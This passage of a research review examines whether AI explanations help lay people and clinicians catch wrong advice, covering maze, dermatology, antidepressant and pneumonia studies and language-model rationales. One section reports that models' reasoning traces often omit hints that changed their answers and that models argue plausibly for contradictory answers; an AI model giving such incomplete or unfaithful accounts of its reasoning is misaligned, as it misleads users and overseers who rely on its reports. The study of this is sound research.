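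The book review results are harder to reconcile with this account. When the system was wrong about a review, people who saw highlighted words were about five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the system's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, and suggest that participants learned to rely on it less. Participants could learn this because they found out after every review whether they had been right, while those in the student and used-car experiments received no such feedback. People may therefore be less influenced by a system's apparent competence once they have seen it make obvious mistakes.

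### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can solve the problem herself, check the system's answer, or accept it without checking, and she weighs the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. An explanation will reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

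Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the explanations in earlier experiments rarely made the AI's advice easier to check than the task was to do. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. Checking those numbers and adding them up took about as much effort as judging the meal. In another, which used LSAT questions, reading and assessing the AI's argument was about as demanding as answering the question.

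Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes, where working out the route alone took much more effort. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them more money. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easier to understand and when the maze was harder.

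Participants in the student experiment also seemed to limit their effort. They took only about half as long over their final answer when the system agreed with their first one. Answering quickly did them little obvious harm. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on students who were harder to judge. Participants in the used-car experiment had little reason to make an effort, because they were paid the same however well they did.

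But effort and reward can't account for all of these results. Bansal and colleagues paid people for accuracy, and their explanations still did not help. In the student experiment, people with written explanations took four times as long over their final answers as people without them, yet the newcomers among them hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Much of that time probably went on reading, but careful reading helps only if the explanation contains information that helps the reader judge whether the answer is right.

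### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but anyone can trace a highlighted path and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which may take impractically long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check.

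When people can verify answers, even a poor system is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system chooses among 1,000 labels for an image and is right 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time on her own can tell at once whether the system's label is correct. She accepts the correct labels and labels the remaining images herself, so she is right 82% of the time (10% + 80% of the remaining 90%).

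Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the system's answer. In the five where the explanations did, including the mazes and the trivia questions with supporting text, people working with the system outperformed both people alone and the system alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did equally well when shown just the system's answer and confidence.

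The split is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were published. They did not measure how easily participants could verify an answer, and some cases are debatable. They count the LSAT arguments as impossible to verify, although a careful reader can often find the flaw in one. A better reason for the classification is that Bansal and colleagues had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so reading one plausible argument could not show that the arguments for the other options were worse.

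Verification can also be partial. Fok and Weld expect, though they did not test it, that a path covering 90% of the way to the exit would save people enough work to be useful. A path that runs through a wall shows that the explanation is wrong, but another route may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, they predict, also without testing it, that showing the shortest path to each exit will help but showing the shortest path to only one will not.

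Feature attributions seldom let a person verify an answer, even partly. They may show a credible reason for a wrong answer, as when they highlight the praise in a negative film review. The system may also reach the right answer for a bad reason, in which case a person who rejects the answer because of the explanation makes a mistake. Attributions are more useful for exposing an obvious fault, such as the system's reliance on the ruler in the skin photographs, but the physician still has to make the diagnosis herself.

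Mishra and colleagues think the used-car explanations failed to improve error detection because they described how the system had reached its verdict without adding evidence about the car. This claim is slightly too strong, since an explanation that mentioned a dent could draw a buyer's attention to something she had missed. She could then confirm the dent in the photograph, but she could not confirm that it made the price too high.

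The three accounts are compatible. People often check an answer when checking is easy and they have a reason to. When checking is laborious or impossible, they have to rely on other cues, and one of the few available is how competent the system seems. The verification account best explains the cases in which explanations helped a person and a system do better together than either did alone, while the competence account explains more of what people do in other cases.

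### Decisions about the future

Some recommendations depend on predictions that nobody can verify when the decision is made, because the event has not happened yet. At least six of the 24 results in Fok and Weld's second group concern predictions of this kind, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay. A judge can confirm the defendant's age and record given in an explanation, but the prediction may still be wrong because of an unforeseeable event a year later.

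A diagnosis is different, because a biopsy can settle whether the physician's patient has melanoma. The judge can order no such test.

The student experiment falls between the two. Participants could not know which students would graduate, but Spillner and colleagues had records of the outcomes. They also found that simple models predicted these outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, so they had to weaken their system to make it err often enough. The table therefore contained enough information to avoid most of the system's mistakes. The explanations showed participants which facts the weakened system had relied on, but not whether it had weighed them sensibly.

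When the outcome is unpredictable, an explanation can at most help the judge estimate whether she or the system is more likely to be right about a defendant. An accurate confidence score gives her part of that estimate directly, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, adding explanations to the score had no measurable benefit.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts test systems against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of users relying on explanations produced after the fact. Predictions can be tested this way, since a court can count how many of a system's earlier forecasts came true. Afroogh and colleagues offer the proposal as a direction for research and do not test whether it would improve decisions. A judge who knew the system's record would have a sound basis for deciding how much weight to give it in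 general, but would still need another way to recognise the cases in which it is wrong.

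## How do doctors and other professionals respond to explanations?

In some experiments doctors resist an AI system's wrong advice better than lay people do, and in others they follow it about as readily as lay people. Explanations have not reliably helped doctors notice which advice is wrong.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from a study of skin diagnosis by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe wrote for MIT's news service that lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while clinicians caught the AI's errors and did best when they saw only its prediction. The results largely support the claim about lay people but provide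 weaker support for the claims about clinicians.

### Two experiments on skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in their preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians, who had been in practice for six years on average, looked at photographs that could show any of 34 skin conditions and named up to three likely diagnoses in their own words. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

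Each participant saw 12 photographs. The AI's mistakes were real, but Xu and colleagues chose the photographs so that it was right on 10 of the 12 for each lay person and about 9.5 of the 12 for each physician.

All participants saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of three explanations:

- a heat map of the photograph
- three similar photographs from the data used to train the AI
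- a short written rationale

Xu and colleagues got the rationale from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, rather than from the model that made the diagnosis. They sent GPT-4V the photograph and the finished diagnosis and asked it to list the reasons for that diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V justified it. The researchers also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident.

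The similar photographs were also one-sided, because they all carried the label that the AI had just given, so none of them could contradict it. If the physician with the suspicious spot looks through ten past cases with their biopsy results, some of those results may contradict the system.

### Lay people followed the rationale either way

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI. They would have been right 83.3% of the time if they had followed the AI on every photograph. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's diagnosis.

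| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as expected if explanations mainly made people defer more. The written rationale had the largest effect in both directions, and it significantly widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice compared with the diagnosis alone. The four formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

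Overall, the rationale helped more than the diagnosis alone because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right on only half of the photographs and people had behaved the same way, they would have lost about four points with the rationale and three with the diagnosis alone.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that a wrong model hurts lay people's performance more than a right one helps it. This is partly because people who are right 70% of the time have 70 correct answers in every 100 that a wrong model could change, and only 30 wrong ones that a right model could fix.

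Allowing for this, lay people still switched more readily to right advice than to wrong advice. Assuming their first answers were equally good whether the AI was right or wrong, with the rationale they corrected about 44% of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their correct answers when it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, the figures were about 28% and 21%, so the rationale made people switch more often in both situations.

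The rationales seldom mentioned signs that were not in the photograph. More often they cited textbook signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale cited its asymmetry. A lay person could see that the mole was asymmetrical, but would need medical training to know that harmless moles can be too. An explanation may therefore be easy to check and still mislead the person checking it.

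Three dermatologists rated the explanations for how correct and how informative they were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained more from a written rationale than from a heat map or from similar photographs, but the formats did not differ significantly when the explanation was good. Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a poor explanation keeps more of its influence when it is written.

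With the AI's help, lay people mainly got better at recognising harmless moles, which meant fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on these moles rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas and overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point.

### Why wrong advice did not lower the physicians' scores

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the correct one 16.1% of the time. Many of the photographs showed conditions that are hard to identify without examining the patient or knowing their history. The AI greatly improved both figures, and the next table shows the increases in percentage points.

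| What physicians saw | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map as well | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs as well | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale as well | +17.7 | +36.9 |

The physicians did best with the prediction alone when judged by their first diagnosis, as Zewe wrote, but best with a heat map when judged by all three diagnoses. Both results are uncertain because Xu and colleagues divided 153 physicians among eight groups, or about 19 in each. The rationale raised first-diagnosis accuracy by 8.1 points less than the prediction alone did, but the true difference could plausibly range from 21 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4 points in favour of the rationale. The experiment therefore gives no sign that explanations made physicians more accurate, and only weak evidence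 that they made them less accurate.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and suggest that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's account, the lead author says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an initial opinion.

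This may well be true, but the physicians' accuracy was already so low that wrong advice could not reduce it much. If a physician's first diagnosis is right on 11 or 12 photographs in 100, wrong advice can lower her accuracy by at most 11 or 12 percentage points. If she replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example, these were the cases in which neither the physician nor the system was right. Accuracy scores do not measure how often physicians switched from one wrong diagnosis to another.

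The physicians also left much of the AI's good advice unused. If they had always put its diagnosis first, about 80% of their first diagnoses would have been correct, but only about 33% were. They more often listed it second or third, and the correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time. This caution would be sensible for a doctor who does not know how accurate the system is. By the usual measures, however, it is underreliance, which also reduces how often people follow wrong advice.

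The rationale did seem to help physicians judge their own accuracy. With it, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without the AI, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy (0.08). The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. Among lay people, the rationale made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the rationales and so thought harder about them. A physician with a better sense of her own uncertainty would know better when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, even if her diagnoses were no more accurate.

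Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin widened when they used a system that was right 47% of the time. The gap narrowed with a system that was right 84% of the time, as it did in Xu and colleagues' own study. They conclude that physicians may adopt wrong predictions when the system is weaker and the case is hard, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a firewall.

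### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis and any explanation. Some first judged each photograph without this help, then saw it and answered again. Others had it from the start, answered, and then reconsidered their answer after it disappeared.

Whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's made no measurable difference to the accuracy of their final answers. Lay people who judged first scored half a point higher than those who saw the AI first, and physicians who judged first scored two points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

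The evidence that seeing the AI first does harm comes from a different measure. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right about a photograph that the AI got wrong. Showing the AI first increased the share of deferential participants among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group that saw the written rationale. Neither increase was statistically significant.

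The measure also works poorly for physicians. Each saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. At 11.5% accuracy, about three quarters of them would get all of those photographs wrong even if they ignored the AI, and the measure would class them as deferential. Zewe reports that the participants who deferred most had done worse without the AI, but part of this link arises because the measure can count lack of skill as deference.

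Xu and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that presenting the AI's suggestions first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they wrote more cautiously that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Participants always received the diagnosis and the explanation together, so the experiment cannot show whether reading an explanation early adds to the harm of seeing the diagnosis early.

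### Clinicians who had more to lose

General practitioners in an earlier experiment were much better at their task to begin with, but wrong advice made them much less accurate. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 of them judged skin lesions before and after receiving what they believed was an AI's assessment. On everyday cases, correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, their correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and their correct decisions about what to do next fell by 29 points, yet their confidence in those decisions rose by 5.7 points.

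These doctors gained 13 points from correct advice on everyday cases and lost 24 from wrong advice. The lay people in the later study gained 9 to 13 points and lost 15 to 21, so general practitioners look no more resilient than the public. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the advice differed, but it supports the suspicion that the physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment kept their scores partly because the scores were so low.

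In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), incorrect recommendations also hurt clinicians' accuracy more than correct ones helped it. Clinicians choosing antidepressants were right 35.7% of the time without a recommendation, 38.4% with a correct one and 29.9% with an incorrect one. Only the drop was statistically significant. Clinicians were wrong nearly two thirds of the time without a recommendation, so they had more room to improve than to get worse, and a lack of room to improve can't explain the difference.

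The clinicians were mostly unaware of this. A clinician cannot look at a patient and verify which antidepressant will work, and their confidence was almost the same whether they saw a correct recommendation, an incorrect one or none. They rated the incorrect recommendations only slightly less useful than the correct ones (3.40 against 3.52).

Neither set of figures compares advice with an explanation to advice without one. Jabbour and colleagues made that comparison in *JAMA* in 2023, using models with a deliberate fault. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), clinicians received patients' symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, then judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with predictions from an AI model, which were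 systematically biased in three of the six.

The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Predictions from the unbiased model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without an explanation and 4.4 with one, so the explanation itself added about 1.5 points. Biased predictions lowered accuracy. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the work, noted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* that explanations did not significantly reduce this harm.

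This result is stronger evidence against explanations than the dermatology study. The explanations were based on the X-ray image, and such explanations should be best at exposing a consistent fault, as when a heat map shows that the skin system is responding to rulers. The clinicians also had medical training and a good deal of information about each patient. "Not significantly" leaves room for a modest benefit, but that isn't enough for an explanation meant as a safeguard. One likely obstacle is that a clinician must recognise an odd explanation as a sign of a fault, and then decide to disregard the prediction, while trying to diagnose the patient.

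### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors may not need explanations to discover that a system is unreliable, because they see what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments that show how physicians respond when the evidence contradicts an AI's classifications. The experiments did not study explanations, so they cannot show whether an explanation would have helped.

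The AI labeled some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not, although all were equally sensitive. Physicians saw the patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one, and then learned how the patient fared. They could have discovered that the labels were meaningless by comparing the two groups' outcomes.

In the first experiment the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, and in the second it did not work at all. In both experiments, the physicians trusted the AI's classification and did not use the outcomes to override it. Vinas and colleagues report that the physicians in the second experiment did not realise that the treatment was completely ineffective.

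These physicians did not learn from the feedback they received, but the lay people who classified book reviews for Bansal and colleagues seemed to rely less on the system once they had seen its mistakes. The lay people found out directly whether each answer was right, whereas a patient's outcome is harder to interpret. A patient may recover without treatment or fail to recover with it, so no single case proves the AI wrong. To notice that it is wrong, a physician has to remember many cases and compare treated patients with untreated ones, separately for each label.

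The AI's labels can also make that comparison harder. If a physician trusts the labels and treats nearly every patient labelled "sensitive" but few of the others, she will have hardly any untreated patients in the first group and hardly any treated patients in the second. She then has much less evidence for judging whether the labels are right.

Medical practice is more like this experiment than like classifying reviews. Doctors learn about outcomes late, if at all, and the outcomes also have other causes. A clinic that wants to know whether its system misclassifies patients will probably learn more from analysing its records than from its doctors' impressions.

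### Does expertise help doctors choose?

Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, experts should reject an AI's advice both more often and more selectively than novices do.

Xu and colleagues compared physicians with medical students on the same photographs. They report that students relied more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were more easily misled by a language model's explanations. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Because the measure of deference partly reflects skill, these figures are weak evidence that experts are more independent. The students' heavier reliance on both right and wrong advice is better evidence, but it suggests that the groups differ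 in how much advice they follow, not in how well they choose it.

Figures on ear disease separate the two more clearly. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made diagnoses from images of the inside of the ear, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The table shows what they did in those cases.

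| Clinicians | Disagreements with the AI | Accepted its advice | Right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 76 | 65.8% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 187 | 84.0% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 236 | 79.7% | 8 of 48 |

Professors rejected the AI's advice about twice as often as senior residents but were no more likely to be right when they rejected it, and more than half of their rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. Junior residents did worst, with only one rejection in six ending in a correct diagnosis. Training therefore seems to make doctors better at judging when to reject advice up to a point, but the professors' more frequent rejections had no visible benefit. The numbers are small, and professors may have rejected advice mainly on the most difficult images.

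The AI was accurate enough that accepting its advice was nearly always the better choice. Clinicians were right in 95.9% of cases when they accepted its advice and in 31.7% when they rejected it. Across all assessments, they corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

In 33 of those 46 errors, the clinician changed a correct first diagnosis even though the AI had agreed with it. In the other 13, the clinician gave up a correct diagnosis that the AI disputed. Counting all 46 errors as overreliance would overstate the problem more than threefold.

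A professor's resistance to advice is more valuable when the system is weak or has a systematic fault. Xu and colleagues looked at the photographs on which people did much better than the AI, or much worse. The AI tended to do better when the signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. An expert who knew this would have reason to trust her own judgment on unusual cases, which is a better basis for rejecting advice than general scepticism.

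### Test cases and real patients

Nearly all of these clinicians judged photographs, written cases or fictitious patients. They could not examine patients or ask them questions, and their mistakes harmed no one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis from a single image is far from ordinary practice. A doctor with a real patient has more information for catching errors and more reason to look for them. She may also have less time, and she does not know that a researcher has made some of the advice wrong on purpose.

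*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes clinicians in African primary care using a language model that commented on their notes and suggested examinations, tests, referrals and treatments. Evaluators reviewed about 1,470 of its responses and found that 99% agreed with local clinical guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) recommended something potentially harmful. They considered the safety concern major in 37 of these and minor in 78.

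The clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 cases and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48, or about two in five. They therefore appeared to adopt at least part of the harmful advice in roughly one consultation in 22.

This would worry a hospital that counted on its staff to catch the system's errors. The result is not directly comparable with that of the dermatology experiment, where wrong advice barely affected the physicians, because the evaluators looked at whether clinicians followed the advice, while Xu and colleagues looked at whether physicians' accuracy fell. Some of the African clinicians may have already intended to take the harmful action before they saw the model's response, in which case following the advice changed nothing. The evaluators also had to infer from records what the clinicians had done and why.

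Nor do these figures show how well the clinicians chose, since that also depends on how much of the model's sound advice they followed.

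## What happens when a language model explains its own answer?

A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Those reasons may leave out what produced the answer, and in experiments they have mostly made people more willing to accept it. Results are more encouraging when people can compare the explanation with a source or with the details of the question.

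### Traces, summaries and justifications

Three kinds of text can accompany a model's answer, and they can look alike. One is a reasoning trace, the working that a model generates before it answers. The model draws on this text as it continues writing, so the trace can affect the answer. However, the computation behind each word happens in the network's activations and does not necessarily appear in the trace.

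Many users never see the trace. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary of it, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The summary may misdescribe the trace, which may itself misdescribe the computation.

When someone gives a model a question and a finished answer and asks for reasons, the justification it writes cannot have influenced that answer. The written rationales in the dermatology experiment were produced this way.

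Suppose the physician sends a language model her photograph of the spot and a referral letter in which a colleague suspects melanoma. In the trace, the model might first call the spot harmless, then mention the letter and change its assessment. A summary or later justification might list only the ragged edge and uneven colour. In that case, she could learn of the letter's influence only from the trace, and only if the model had recorded it there.

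### Does the rationale mention what changed the answer?

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should mention the hint. The physician could run a similar test by submitting the same photograph with and without the letter.

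In an early test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to models that produce long reasoning traces and checked whether the traces mentioned them. When a hint had changed the answer, the traces of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

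These percentages depend on the test. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions rather than planting hints, for example by asking whether one place is south of another and then asking the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions and gave a plausible argument each time. The best reasoning models did this much less often than models omitted hints in Chen and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that a model can answer consistently and still leave part of what influenced it out of its explanation.

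A hint test can show that a rationale is incomplete, but it can't show that the rest is invented, because the model may have used the evidence it describes as well as the hint. A rationale that mentions the hint may also be incomplete, since researchers check only for the influence they planted. The physician has a harder task because she doesn't know which influence to look for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 date from early 2025, and later models may do better or worse. Researchers are still checking the tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for judging how reliable existing measures of faithfulness are.

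Readers seem unable to make up for these omissions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones. They also cite work, some of it their own, in which correct reasoning traces were only loosely related to correct answers. If so, readers cannot safely judge whether an answer is right by checking the trace for mistakes.

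### Judging answers without being able to check them

Palod and colleagues then tested how these texts affect people who know enough to follow an explanation but usually cannot solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges.

Each person saw eight problems with an answer from DeepSeek R1, which was right on four and wrong on four, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned three dollars, plus 25 cents for each right judgement. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

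- The first group saw only the answer.
- The second also saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace.
- The third saw a summary of the trace, written by another model in under 250 words.
- The fourth saw a one-sided justification, for which a separate model had to explain why the answer was correct.
- The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer, also from a separate model.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. If someone accepts six answers and two are wrong, her false trust is 33%. Half of the eight answers in this experiment were wrong, so anyone who accepted all of them would score 50%.

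| What people saw | Answers judged correct | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They acknowledge the high figure in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same background.

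False trust falls when people accept fewer wrong answers, but also when they accept more right ones. The next table shows these behaviours separately. Its third column is the first column minus the second, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
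| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also report precision and recall, based on slightly different counts, which imply that people accepted 55% of wrong answers with a trace and 53% without. In both sets of figures, the trace mainly raised acceptance of right answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. These figures do not support that conclusion for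 traces.

The conclusion fits the one-sided justification somewhat better, because only that text clearly raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. But it raised acceptance of right answers by more than three times as much.

People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw arguments for and against than when they saw the answer alone. The paper calls this the only format with that effect, but summaries had it too, to a lesser degree. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with arguments for and against, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with traces did.

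### How much 25 people per group can show

Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons, although they describe one of their findings as significant. Each acceptance rate in the second table rests on about 100 judgements, four from each participant. Showing participants arguments for and against an answer lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by seven percentage points compared with showing the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the true effect between a fall of 21 points and a rise of 7.

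The same calculation suggests that traces raised acceptance of right answers by between 2 and 28 points. This is the clearest difference in the experiment, but it may not be statistically significant in a proper analysis. One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so 100 judgements from 25 people contain less information than 100 from 100 people. The five groups also allow many comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. The experiment therefore cannot show which type of explanation is best, and explanations that give arguments for and against an answer are promising but unproven.

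The result would also differ with a more accurate system. People judged equally well with traces and with arguments for and against because half of the answers were wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and people behave as they did in the experiment. With traces, they would accept about 68 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they would accept about 61 right answers and 4.7 wrong ones. The arguments would therefore prevent less than one error but lead people to reject nearly seven more right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could well be true for a physician who might miss a melanoma.

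### Doubts that fit any answer

In one of the problems, the model correctly evaluates an integral. The argument for its answer works through the calculation. The argument against it lists mistakes someone might make, such as misapplying the symmetry rule, getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result, but includes no claim that the model made any of them. The same list would fit nearly any answer to the problem. It may prompt a reader to check those steps, but a reader who can't do the calculation learns little from it about this particular answer.

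When people saw arguments against an answer, they rejected more right answers and more wrong ones than when they saw one-sided justifications. Bansal and colleagues might have expected this from their own experiments with two-sided explanations. But the arguments seem to have done more than spread general doubt, because people accepted the same share of answers as when they saw the answer alone, and more of the answers they accepted were right. With so few participants, this improvement too could be due to chance.

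The effect of an explanation also depended on whether people thought they could solve the problem themselves. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Among people who thought they might solve it, those shown arguments for and against the answer judged 64.0% of answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for those shown a trace. Among people who said they could not solve it, those shown a trace did slightly better (58.9% against 56.7%) and also had lower false trust. One-sided justifications helped this group least, with 51.2% correct judgements and false trust of 53.6%, close to the figures for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues' claim that arguments for and against help most when people are not confident they can solve the problem therefore holds for the first group but not the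 second.

### The most convincing account came from another model

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided justifications came from a model that had not produced the answer and was told to defend it. The traces, rated lowest, were the only texts that DeepSeek R1 had generated on the way to its answer. This ranking fits Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, although nobody has shown that these traces were faithful.

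People judged 86.7% of answers correct when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group and 44% in the second were actually correct. How helpful a trace seemed was therefore only a weak sign of whether the answer was right, and people relied on it far too much.

In this experiment, people accepted the most wrong answers with the favourite explanation format. A hospital that chose a format by asking its staff which one best explained the system's answer could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

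### Sources and contradictions

Participants in the experiment above had no other information to check the explanation against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied responses that also contain links to sources. They first asked people to think aloud while using a language model, and found that explanations, contradictions within explanations, and sources all affected how much people relied on the model. They then tested these features in a controlled experiment with general-knowledge questions.

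Explanations increased reliance on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. When people had links to sources, they relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced overreliance. They are a useful warning for people who notice them, but a model that writes more consistently will produce fewer of them even if its answers are no more accurate.

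It is less clear why the sources helped. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report that participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, and suggest that the sources may have worked mainly by looking credible. This could explain why people accepted more right answers, but credible-looking links should also have led them to accept more wrong ones. Instead, they relied less on wrong answers, probably in part because a minority opened the links.

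Kim and colleagues had also checked that their sources contained accurate, high-quality information. In ordinary use, a language model may cite a source that does not support its answer or does not exist. In those cases, a link helps only people who open it and may mislead those who don't.

### When the evidence is on the same screen

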